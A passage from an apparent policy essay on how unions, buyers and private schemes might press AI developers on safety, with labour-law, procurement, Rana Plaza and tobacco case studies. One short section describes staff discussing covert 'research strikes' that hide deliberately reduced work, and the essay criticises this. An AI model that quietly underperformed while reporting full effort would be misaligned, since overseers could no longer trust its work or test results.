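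The clearest concession so far came after Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had supported the union, resigned because she believed DeepMind's military contracts did not require enough human oversight of decisions to kill. She then publicised a clause in researchers' contracts that bars them from criticising DeepMind for life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that Google will ease the terms for new hires. Steinhorn, who is sympathetic to the campaign, writes that it also wants to amend existing contracts. Easing the clause could matter for safety, because former employees are among the few people who can tell outsiders what a developer does internally. But it is a much smaller concession than giving up a military contract would be.

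### Whether a union can bargain over ethics

DeepMind's management argues that a recognised union could not make it negotiate over which projects staff work on. The *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* largely supports this. When the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) imposes recognition, the employer has to bargain only over "pay, hours and holidays", unless both sides agree to add other subjects. The two unions used the same wording in their campaign across Google UK, and Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asked staff to support bargaining on those subjects.

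Courts have read the phrase fairly broadly. The airline Jet2 refused to negotiate with its pilots' union over most rostering rules, partly because they would not give individual pilots enforceable rights. According to Old Square Chambers' *Judgment handed down in BALPA v Jet2.com Ltd by Court of Appeal* (2017), the court rejected that argument and held that a proposal only has to relate to pay, hours or holidays. DeepMind's union might therefore be able to demand that nobody lose pay for turning down a military project, but a demand to cancel the project would be much harder to fit into those three subjects.

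The Court of Appeal's judgment in *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017) sets out a broader definition of collective bargaining that applies elsewhere in the Act. That definition includes "allocation of work or the duties of employment", which seems to cover a right to refuse projects. DeepMind could agree to bargain over this, but the CAC could not force it to.

British law protects strikes in disputes over a wider range of subjects than those on which the CAC can impose bargaining. In 1977 BBC staff threatened not to transmit the Cup Final by satellite because viewers in apartheid South Africa would be able to receive it. In *British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn*, the Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute, so the law did not protect the threatened action. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it could have become a trade dispute if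 the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts.

DeepMind's staff are asking for something very similar. On Denning's reasoning, a strike for an individual right to refuse work would be easier to defend in law than a strike to make Google leave the Pentagon deal. But his remark did not decide the case, and Parliament has since narrowed the definition of a trade dispute.

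Some DeepMind staff have discussed "research strikes", in which they would avoid work likely to improve Gemini significantly and hide this by continuing to make smaller updates. A secret strike would probably not be legally protected, because a union has to hold a ballot and give the employer notice. It would also set a bad precedent for safety. A developer needs to know whether its researchers are doing the work they report, especially if that work includes testing a model for dangers.

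American law protects employees who act together over their pay and working conditions, even if they have no union. It gives much weaker protection to a protest about what customers do with a product, unless staff can connect it to their own jobs. Supervisors, who may include some senior researchers, have no such protection. An employer must bargain with a recognised union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". That list is broader than the British one, but the Supreme Court has left many basic business decisions to management. A developer would probably have to negotiate over layoffs that follow from a new contract, but not over whether to sign it.

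American unions also have little freedom to put pressure on other companies. In 1980 dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargoes because of the invasion of Afghanistan. The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that this was an illegal secondary boycott, since the importers and shippers it hurt had no dispute with the union. British law restricts such boycotts too, so a union at DeepMind could not lawfully call a strike at OpenAI to stop staff there taking over work that Google had refused.

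### Staff against the board at OpenAI

The strongest display of staff power at a frontier developer was the revolt that helped reverse Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Most of the directors who had removed Altman then left the board.

The staff had advantages that DeepMind's campaigners lack. Nearly all of them signed, Microsoft had publicly offered them jobs, and the investors wanted the same result. They also had a financial reason to act, because the dismissal endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many may simply have thought the board had made a bad decision and explained it badly.

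Even if the staff cared about safety, their victory could weaken future boards, which now know what may happen if they dismiss a popular chief executive. A company's leaders may also want more caution than its staff do. If a developer paused a model for three months and its researchers left for a rival that had not paused, their move would reduce safety by giving the rival their scarce skills.

A few dissenters have much less power than a nearly unanimous workforce. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and argues that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI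 denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. A developer needs to protect its secrets, including from well-meaning but careless employees. But the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Staff could become more cautious even if OpenAI's account is correct.

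California's SB 53 offers limited help in such cases. It protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to address it, but it doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators. Legislators could extend it to cover reports to evaluators who already have the developer's permission to work with it, which would protect employees who talk to them without allowing staff to publish trade secrets.

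### What writers, actors and dockworkers won

According to official American figures cited by Steinhorn, 3.7 per cent of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to unions, compared with 10 per cent in other industries. Unions are much stronger in some of the industries that buy or use AI, and they have won enforceable limits on it.

Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and its actors for 118. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024, then settled the automation issue in a six-year contract in 2025.

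| Workers | What employers cannot do | What they can do, and on what terms | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2023 | Treat AI as a writer, or make a writer use it | Give writers AI-generated material if they disclose it. Writers may use AI if the company agrees. | Grievances and arbitration |
| Actors, 2023 | Create or use a digital replica without the consent the contract requires | Use a replica with consent for a described purpose, and usually with pay. Use a wholly synthetic performer after notifying the union and giving it a chance to bargain. | Grievances and arbitration |
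| Dockworkers, 2025 | Install equipment that works without any human involvement | Install semi-automated equipment after agreeing on staffing | Joint committees and arbitration |

The dockworkers' ban protects jobs directly, since a port cannot avoid it by paying one willing worker. The actors' contract relies more on individual consent, and an unknown actor who needs the part may find it hard to refuse. The writers' contract lets studios use AI alongside writers but makes it difficult to use AI to cut their pay or credit. It leaves open whether studios may train AI on existing scripts, and the union only reserved the right to argue that they may not.

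Enforcement is easiest when the union can see the violation. In June 2024 the dockworkers' union broke off national contract talks after finding that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automatic gate to process lorries without its members. It is harder for a writer who receives a rough outline to tell whether a producer or a chatbot wrote it.

A union may object to an AI version of a performer even when the performer or their family has consented. In 2025 the actors' union filed a complaint with the federal labour board over an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in the video game *Fortnite*. The family of the original actor, James Earl Jones, had agreed to it, but the union argued that the company should have bargained with the union before replacing its members' work.

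### Whether protecting jobs reduces catastrophic risk

Job protection probably does little to reduce catastrophic risk. None of these clauses affects how a developer trains a model, whether it tests the model's ability to help someone make biological weapons, or how well it contains an AI agent. The three unions represent roughly 220,000 people, about 0.14 per cent of American workers, so they can hardly reduce demand for AI enough to slow its development. If many more unions won similar terms, developers would earn less from replacing workers, but they would still earn money from other customers.

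These clauses could help more with the gradual loss of human control over important work. A port that keeps trained crane operators can keep working if its software fails or is hacked. A hospital or power company that has dismissed everyone who knew how to do the job may have to keep using a system it no longer trusts.

Keeping a person in the job is not enough to make an AI system safe. Suppose a contract requires a human to approve every decision the system makes, and it makes 1,000 in an eight-hour shift. The worker has about 29 seconds for each. She will probably approve nearly all of them, and the employer can then blame her for the mistakes. A clause written for safety would limit the number of decisions per person, let workers stop the system without losing pay, and require regular practice working without it. Unions have experience bargaining over staffing levels and the right to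 stop dangerous work, so they could ask for these terms without understanding how a model works.

Campaigning for job security may also be the best way for unions to recruit members. In July 2026 union leaders delivered a petition for layoff protections signed by 4,500 Google workers, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). That is about seven times as many as signed that spring's letter against classified work. The comparison is rough, because the petition's organisers may have had more time or reached more people. Still, a union that grew by defending jobs would have more members to support it in a dispute about safety, if they were willing to use their bargaining power that way.

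### Sydney's green bans

Australian building workers showed in the 1970s that a union can stop projects for reasons unrelated to its members' pay. In 1971 a group of women in the Sydney suburb of Hunters Hill asked the New South Wales branch of the Builders Labourers Federation to help them save Kelly's Bush, an area of bushland where the developer A. V. Jennings planned to build expensive houses. The union first asked them to show that they had local support, and about 600 people came to a public meeting. The union then refused to let its members work on the site.

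Jennings said it would use non-union labour. Its workers on an office block elsewhere in Sydney replied that if it did, they would never finish that building. Jennings gave up, and Kelly's Bush is now a public park. By 1974 the union had imposed more than 40 such "green bans", which held up projects worth around A$3 billion and helped save historic districts such as the Rocks.

The evidence that refusal worked is much stronger for Kelly's Bush than for Project Maven. Any company trying to build on Kelly's Bush would have faced the same union, whereas another company could analyse drone footage. Sydney was also in a building boom, so a delay was expensive and dismissed labourers could find other work. The residents gave the union a reason to think it was acting for the public and not just for its leaders' politics.

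The bans ended because the union's national leaders, with support from employers, took over the New South Wales branch in 1975 and expelled the people who had led the campaign. Members had backed the bans while there was plenty of work, but the boom had ended by then.

AI developers would be harder to stop than Jennings because they can move work between offices, and Google employs only about 7,000 of its people in Britain. A refusal would be most effective against work that depends on a particular team, such as a training run that only a few dozen people know how to manage. It would also help if the staff had public support and a demand the company could meet, such as delaying the run until outsiders had tested the containment.

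### Asbestos in Quebec

Unions can also defend a dangerous industry. In 1949 about 5,000 asbestos miners in Quebec went on strike for more than four months, partly to make the companies control the dust that was damaging their lungs. Decades later, when governments around the world were banning asbestos, Quebec union leaders helped defend it. Unions joined the industry and the Canadian and Quebec governments in supporting the Chrysotile Institute, which promoted the "safe use" of chrysotile, the kind of asbestos that Quebec mined. Its chairman, Clément Godbout, had led the province's largest union federation.

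The World Health Organization says every kind of asbestos causes cancer. By the 2000s Quebec was selling most of its asbestos to poorer countries, where many of the builders and factory workers who handled it had little protection. The unions had good reason to fight dust in their members' workplaces, but those members would have lost their jobs if the mines had closed, and the people who benefited would mostly have been strangers. Canada did not ban asbestos until 2018, several years after the last mines closed. The unions were only part of the lobby that defended it, so nobody can say how much earlier a ban would have come without them.

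The union campaign at DeepMind is unusual because it began with concern about harm to people outside the company. But if the CWU and Unite win the ballot, they will represent everyone in the bargaining unit, including people who voted against them or whose savings are mostly in Google shares. Those employees might prefer higher pay to an ethics board, and British law would require Google to negotiate over pay but not over an ethics board.

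## Buying AI on safety conditions

A company that buys AI can ask for safety conditions before it signs a contract. Cibralic and colleagues list this among the steps major purchasers could take. Whether the developer agrees depends on what the condition costs, how much the buyer spends, and whether the buyer could realistically buy from another developer.

### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a bank plans to spend $20 million a year on an AI agent that handles disputed card payments. The agent will read customers' messages, look up transactions and issue refunds. The bank's procurement officer first classifies the use by risk. The officer puts this agent in the highest class because it moves money and reads text written by strangers. An agent that drafts replies for staff to check would need little scrutiny.

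The officer then sends the vendor a questionnaire about which model the agent runs on, who can see the bank's data, which dangers the vendor tested for, and what has gone wrong in the past year. A vendor that wants the sale has good reason to give favorable answers, so the officer also asks for evidence, such as raw test results and outside audits. If the vendor offers a certificate, the officer checks that it covers this agent and not just the vendor's paperwork.

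Next, the bank should negotiate the contract while at least two vendors are still competing, because a vendor that knows it has won has little reason to accept new conditions.

Before launch, the bank tests the agent on the bank's past disputes. If the agent handles 1,000 of them without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. At 2 million disputes a year, that would mean 6,000 serious errors a year. The bank might therefore let the agent refund only small sums at first and raise the limit as the agent's record improves.

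After launch, staff check a sample of the agent's decisions and repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model. The bank also has to be able to stop using the vendor, because otherwise its only way to enforce the contract is to sue. It should keep its instructions, test cases and logs in a form that another vendor's model can use, and practise running the service without the agent.

### Which clauses protect outsiders

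| Clause | What the bank gets | Does it protect other people? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | An assessor can check the vendor's safeguards | Only if the audit covers more than the bank's own data and service |
| Incident notice | The vendor reports failures within, say, 72 hours | Only if it covers failures elsewhere and the bank may tell the authorities |
| Notice of model changes | Time to retest, and perhaps a right to keep the old version for a while | A little, because fewer untested changes reach the bank's customers |
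| Limits on the agent's permissions | A cap on refunds and a list of tools the agent may use | Yes, because the agent can do less damage to anyone |
| Indemnity | The vendor pays certain claims against the bank | Indirectly, by making the vendor pay for more of the harm |
| Termination | The bank can leave without a penalty | Only if harm to others, or a broken safety promise, lets the bank leave |

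Buyers usually write these clauses to protect themselves, since customers tend to undervalue harm to others. But small changes would make some of the clauses protect outsiders too. For example, a duty to report incidents "affecting the service" would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which happened during OpenAI's internal training and tests. If the clause had also covered any unauthorised access by the vendor's models, customers would have had a right to be told about the breach.

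Outsiders usually can't enforce the contract. If the agent wrongly reverses a payment to a shopkeeper, the shopkeeper may be able to sue for negligence, but he can't sue merely because the vendor broke a promise to the bank, and he depends on the bank to enforce that promise.

A buyer's contract clause can also make other people less safe. Many businesses want the vendor to delete their prompts immediately to protect their secrets, but this leaves the vendor with fewer records for detecting customers who use the model to plan cyberattacks. A better clause would let the vendor keep records briefly and use them only for safety checks.

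### Anthropic's uncapped indemnities

An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic discloses uncapped indemnities in its prospectus. An uncapped indemnity has no limit on the amount paid, but it can still cover only a narrow set of claims. In the standard customer terms that ConductAtlas archived, Anthropic promises to defend paying customers against claims that their authorised use of Claude, or its output, infringes someone's intellectual property. An indemnity with that scope would not cover the losses if an AI agent emptied a stranger's bank account.

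Anthropic's contracts cap its liability for other losses, but the company warns in its prospectus that the caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims about autonomous agents, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Anthropic also says in the prospectus that it is unclear whether the law will treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else.

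Suppose the bank's agent causes other people $30 million of losses, and they successfully sue the bank. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the vendor pays at most $20 million and the bank pays the rest. An uncapped indemnity for agents' actions would make the vendor pay the full $30 million, giving the vendor more reason to prevent the accident and the bank less. The parties could instead split the loss according to who controlled the cause, with the vendor paying for faults in the model and the bank paying if it gave the agent too much access. In a catastrophe, either indemnity would cover only as much as the vendor could pay.

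### The arithmetic of bargaining

If the vendor earns $50 billion a year, the bank's $20 million is 0.04 per cent of its revenue. Five hundred such buyers would supply $10 billion, or 20 per cent. A vendor that cares only about profit will accept a condition when

q × m × R > C

where R is what the buyers spend each year, m is the share of it that the vendor would lose as profit if they left, q is the chance that they leave if it refuses, and C is the yearly cost of the condition.

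Suppose m is half and the condition is a $50 million programme of outside security tests. If the bank left, the vendor would lose at most $10 million of profit, so it will refuse even if the bank is certain to leave. If the group left, the vendor would lose $5 billion, so it should agree if it thinks the chance of that is above 1 per cent. Cheap conditions don't need a group. Sixty days' notice of a model change, for example, might cost the vendor so little that one determined buyer could get it.

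The group's threat to switch vendors depends on its members' willingness to carry it out. If switching would cost each member $3 million and the security tests would save it $500,000 a year in expected losses, a member would need six years to recover the cost. Most members would stay, and the vendor would know it. Each buyer would also benefit from the tests whether or not it joined the group, so it has reason to let others take the risk. Buyers can partly solve this by designing their systems to work with several models, which makes q larger before they ask for anything.

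Anthropic's finances suggest that customers have more power now than they may have later. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic must pay for much of the computing power it has ordered even if they buy very little.

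Anthropic is offering lower rates to customers that commit to a minimum spend over several years. A customer that accepts can leave less easily, so it should ask for safety conditions before it signs. Most of Anthropic's business is not yet covered by such commitments. As of June, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, less than two-thirds of the $16.8 billion it earned in the third quarter.

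There is also some evidence that customers react when they dislike a product. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed to 45 per cent in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz blames partly on unpopular models and problems with data retention. He does not mention customers leaving over harm to other people.

### Acting together without breaking the law

Competition law makes it risky for buyers to act as a group. American courts can treat an agreement among competitors to boycott a supplier as illegal, although they usually weigh the benefits and harms of joint purchasing. In guidance for health care, US agencies used to say they would not normally challenge joint purchasing that made up less than 35 per cent of a product's sales, if the purchases cost each member less than 20 per cent of its revenue. They withdrew that guidance in 2023, so buyers now lack even this rough benchmark. Under the European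 Commission's 2023 guidelines, joint purchasing is unlikely to cause concern when the members' combined share is no more than 15 per cent in both the market where they buy and the market where they sell.

A lawsuit can deter a group before a court rules. In August 2024 the social media company X sued an advertisers' association over an alleged boycott. Within days, the association closed its Global Alliance for Responsible Media, which had written common standards for online content, citing limited resources.

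AI buyers would face less legal risk if they published a common set of contract clauses and let each company decide whether to use them. But this would weaken the threat to leave a vendor that refuses the clauses, because no company would have promised to do so. A binding boycott would give buyers the most leverage, but it would also carry the greatest legal risk.

Even a lawful group of buyers would have few suppliers to choose from. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominate the business market, so if all three refuse a condition, buyers must accept the refusal or use a weaker model. Buyers can run an open-weight model on their own computers, which gives them more control over changes to the model and over their data. But they would have no contract with a developer who could promise outside audits, and anyone else can run the same model without safeguards.

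### What buyers asked for

Large buyers have begun to ask more of their suppliers, mostly to protect themselves and the people they serve. In April 2025 Patrick Opet, JPMorgan Chase's head of information security, published an open letter telling the bank's software suppliers to put security ahead of rushing out new features. He cited an AI calendar tool with access to company email as an example of the danger. The bank had already cut itself off from some suppliers after attackers compromised them, so its demands had some force.

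FINOS, a group that develops open-source software for finance, brings banks and cloud companies together to write common controls for AI services. In 2025, American universities added questions about AI to HECVAT, the questionnaire they share for checking suppliers. A shared questionnaire saves work for both buyers and vendors, and makes it harder for a vendor to dismiss a difficult question as peculiar to one customer.

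In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published AI guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, to monitor the tool after purchase, and to report safety problems confidentially. Hospitals care about accreditation, so the Joint Commission could be a powerful enforcer, but this guidance is voluntary.

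These efforts mainly concern data security, accuracy and the safety of patients or students. They could make everyday AI failures rarer, but a hospital that follows the guidance carefully may still not know whether its vendor can contain the next model during training.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Buyers can also push for fewer restrictions, as the US defence department did in 2026. Anthropic's contracts banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) describes what followed. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording, and Anthropic refused. In early March he declared Claude a supply chain risk,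 and the department ordered Claude removed from its systems within 180 days.

Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates basic rights. The Pentagon argued that a supplier's restrictions could make a system fail during an operation. A bank would also worry about an agent that might stop working without warning.

Courts have ruled differently on the dispute under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism (Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). She blocked a government-wide ban and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

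On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain. The majority rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the court to reconsider on 13 October. In late November, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

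As an ordinary customer, the Pentagon had little power over Anthropic. Their 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million, about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. But Anthropic says the supply chain label cost it billions of dollars in business. Most of the pressure on Anthropic came from the government's power to affect what other customers bought, a power that banks and hospitals don't have.

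Anthropic kept its restrictions, and the Pentagon found other suppliers. OpenAI made a deal within hours of Anthropic's punishment, and Google later accepted "any lawful purpose" terms. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disagreements with the Pentagon. If so, the public will hear less about which safeguards a large buyer has asked a developer to remove.

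Commercial buyers can push in the same direction, though less dramatically. They may ask for faster releases, models that refuse fewer requests, or lower prices that leave less money for testing. A developer that wants to keep a safeguard needs to be able to do without customers who object to it.

### Rana Plaza

Clothing brands used their buying power to protect people who were neither buyers nor sellers, but only after a disaster. On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Most were garment workers, and many had been making clothes for Western brands. Cracks had appeared in the building the day before. A bank on a lower floor kept its staff away, but factory managers ordered their workers back inside.

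Private auditors had inspected two of the factories under a code written for European retailers. TÜV Rheinland, the certifier in the breast implant scandal, had audited one of them the previous year. The audits dealt mainly with working conditions, and their defenders said nobody had asked the auditors to assess the building's structure. The brands had focused on a clean audit of the factories, but the building was unsafe.

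Unions and campaigners then pressed brands to sign the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 eventually did. It differed from the earlier audits in several ways:

- **It was binding.** Two global union federations signed it with the brands and could take a brand to arbitration.
- **It named the factories.** Independent engineers inspected each one, and anyone could read the reports and follow the repairs online.
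- **It made refusal costly.** Brands had to stop buying from a factory that would not make repairs.
- **It dealt with money.** Brands paid for the inspections and had to make sure that factories could afford the repairs.
- **It involved workers.** The Accord trained safety committees, took complaints and protected workers' right to refuse dangerous work.

By October 2014 its engineers had inspected 1,106 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards, an average of about 72 per factory. They judged 17 buildings so weak that they recommended stopping work, and told another 110 factories to urgently reduce the weight on their floors. Most factories missed their repair deadlines, but by 2018 the factories had fixed about 85 per cent of the hazards found in the first inspections.

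The unions also brought two arbitration cases against the brands in 2016, arguing that the brands had not made their suppliers carry out repairs on time or ensured that the suppliers could pay for the repairs. One brand settled in January 2018 for $2.3 million, most of it to repair more than 150 factories. The Accord also cut off more than 100 suppliers that failed to cooperate.

It is less clear that the Accord's binding contract was responsible for its repair record. North American brands, including Walmart and Gap, set up a separate programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no comparable power to enforce it. The Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93 per cent of their repairs by the end of 2018. That is at least as high as the Accord's figure, but many factories supplied brands in both programmes, so some of the Alliance's progress may be due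 to the Accord. Both figures are also self-reported.

The Accord's inspections did not at first cover boilers. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at a factory covered by the Accord and killed 13 people, and the Accord later added boilers to its inspections. The brands also had no power over factories that did not supply them, such as the Bangladeshi food factory where a fire killed more than 50 people in 2021.

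### What researchers could measure

The repairs are good evidence that buyers changed what factories did, but the effect on workers is harder to measure. Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath compared garment workers with other Bangladeshi workers before and after the collapse. Their index of working conditions rose by about 0.8 standard deviations more in the garment industry, which is a large improvement. But the government had also raised the minimum wage and changed labour law, so the study measures the whole response to Rana Plaza, not just the Accord.

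Laura Boudreau published a cleaner test in 2024. Bangladeshi law already required factories to have safety committees, where workers and managers discuss hazards, but many of the committees were weak. Boudreau worked with the Alliance's 29 buyers and 84 of their suppliers. The buyers enforced the law at a randomly chosen half of the factories for nearly a year. The other factories continued as before, so she could separate the effect of enforcement from other changes in the industry.

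Compliance with the law rose, and stronger committees led to small improvements in objective measures of safety. Boudreau found no loss of wages, jobs or productivity. But the benefits went mainly to well-managed factories. Badly managed ones did not become safer, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. An AI buyer that asks every vendor for a safety committee might likewise help mainly the vendors that are already well managed.

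The experiment tested one additional demand at factories that buyers were already inspecting, so it does not measure the effect of the Accord's building repairs, and its finding about jobs does not apply to the whole reform. Kevin Grier, Towhid Mahmood and Benjamin Powell compared Bangladesh's garment industry with a weighted mix of other countries and estimated that the safety campaign left it with about a third fewer factories and over a quarter fewer jobs than it would otherwise have had. Some of the lost factories were probably the most dangerous, but the loss of jobs still hurt workers.

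Buyers could have paid more of the cost of repairs. Mark Anner, a labour researcher, found that the prices brands paid for Bangladeshi clothes fell by about 13 per cent in the years after the Rana Plaza factory collapse. A brand that asks for both repairs and a lower price gives its supplier a reason to cut spending where the brand is less likely to notice.

### An accord for AI buyers

AI buyers could copy the Accord by signing a binding agreement with one another to stop buying from any developer that refuses inspection. An outside organisation could take a buyer that broke the agreement to arbitration. This would make the buyers' threat to leave more believable and give someone other than the buyers a right to enforce conditions meant to protect outsiders. Inspectors could publish their findings about each developer by name, with deadlines for fixing the problems.

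AI buyers would have a much weaker bargaining position than clothing brands had in Bangladesh. A garment factory often depended on a few brands, which could order from thousands of other factories. Frontier AI has thousands of buyers and a handful of developers. AI inspectors also have few accepted standards for catastrophic risk, whereas the engineers who inspected garment factories could apply building codes.

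The Accord's brands signed after their labels were found in the rubble. A bank that uses the same model as everyone else would face much less embarrassment if that model harmed strangers. Cloud companies and large software firms that resell frontier models probably have the best chance of any buyers of starting an AI accord, because each buys far more than $20 million worth and would have its name attached to an accident. But several, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, also profit from frontier developers' growth as investors or suppliers.

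## Whether private measures delay or prepare legislation

If AI buyers formed a binding accord, legislators might copy its terms into law or decide that a law was no longer needed. Critics argue that private schemes satisfy the public and legislators, which delays or weakens legislation. Defenders argue that the schemes produce methods and data, and create groups that want a law, such as certifiers who would get work from it. Boiler laws support the defenders' argument, because American states adopted a code that engineers had already written. Asilomar supports both arguments, since the scientists' statement led to federal funding rules but biologists lobbied against a statute.

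A scheme can delay a law and also improve it. Suppose a law that starts in two years would prevent $1 billion of harm a year, or $8 billion over ten years. A private scheme that prevents $0.2 billion a year delays the law by two more years, but legislators learn from it and write a law that prevents $1.3 billion a year. Over the same ten years, the total is

4 × $0.2 billion + 6 × $1.3 billion = $8.6 billion

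so the delay was worth it. Over five years it was not, because the earlier law would have prevented $3 billion and the scheme followed by the better law prevents only $2.1 billion. If the worst dangers from AI could arrive within a few years, a better law later is poor compensation for a delay.

### What evidence would separate the two claims

The order of events is weak evidence of whether a private scheme delayed a law or prepared the way for it. Companies often start a scheme because they expect a law, so one may follow soon afterwards even if the scheme delayed it. Better evidence includes whether legislators dropped their support for a bill and cited the scheme as their reason, whether the eventual law used the scheme's text or tests, and what the scheme's members lobbied for. The members' internal documents would be better still, but these usually become public decades later, if at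 all. Researchers could also compare similar places with and without a scheme, or run experiments.

In Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad's model, from *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. When no regulator is active, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts, which benefits activists. If there is an active regulator, they regulate themselves to head off public rules, which benefits the companies at the activists' expense. A company's promise to regulate itself could therefore be useful while a legislature is deadlocked but harmful once the legislature is ready to act.

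### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*, tested whether voluntary action by firms reduces the demand for law. They ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, three groups that often call for environmental regulation. They gave participants information about firms' voluntary environmental programmes and studied how it affected support for stricter government rules. According to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, the research covered six environmental issues.

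Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation, but only when nearly all the companies in an industry had joined. Malhotra (Stanford GSB, 2019) explains that firms may do more than the law requires to signal that they are solving the problem themselves.

Even a small drop in support can matter. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the US Senate, so a bill with 62 supporters fails if three decide that a voluntary scheme is enough. But the experiments measured opinions, not votes on real bills, and a legislator would normally also hear from the scheme's critics. The results for officials and activists are the most worrying, because they know the subject, so one might expect them to be harder to satisfy.

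The finding about participation suggests a developer that wants a law could help bring one about by refusing to join a voluntary scheme, since one prominent absence may keep up the pressure on legislators. But the developer would then look less responsible than its rivals, and might also behave less responsibly.

### Tobacco

The tobacco industry is the clearest case of companies using private measures to delay legislation. In December 1953, after research linking cigarettes to cancer made headlines, the heads of leading American tobacco companies met with a public relations firm at the Plaza Hotel in New York. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In it they promised to put people's health first and announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, a research body renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

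The council paid for some genuine science, but a 1978 Philip Morris memo described it as having been set up as an industry "shield". In May 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice-president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, wrote that the industry had followed a "holding strategy" for nearly twenty years. The strategy included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" and calling for more research.

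The industry's voluntary codes had a similar purpose. In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and the Federal Trade Commission soon proposed compulsory warnings on packets and in advertisements. In April the companies announced an advertising code with an outside administrator, who could impose fines of up to $100,000. The Commission issued its rule that June, but Congress replaced it in 1965 with a law that required a mild warning on packets and blocked compulsory warnings in advertisements until mid-1969. A ban on broadcast advertising took effect in 1971. The Food and Drug Administration gained broad power over tobacco only in 2009, 55 years after the Frank Statement.

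In 1990 the Tobacco Institute began new programmes against smoking by young people. A discussion paper from January 1991 said the programmes would help discourage restrictions on advertising, partly by "seizing the political center and forcing the anti-tobacco groups to an extreme".

These documents prove what the industry intended, but not how many years of delay its codes and research body caused. Politicians from tobacco-growing states, ordinary lobbying and the industry's public denials also delayed legislation. AI also differs from tobacco in that cigarette companies could not remove most of the harm without selling fewer cigarettes, whereas an AI developer can improve its containment and still sell its model. Leaders of several AI companies also say openly that the technology could be catastrophic, but a company that believes this can still prefer its own code, which it can rewrite,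 to legislation.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by their boards.

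The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company has now promised.

| Deadline | Promise |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up an in-house group to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls |
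| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to get an independent board committee to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

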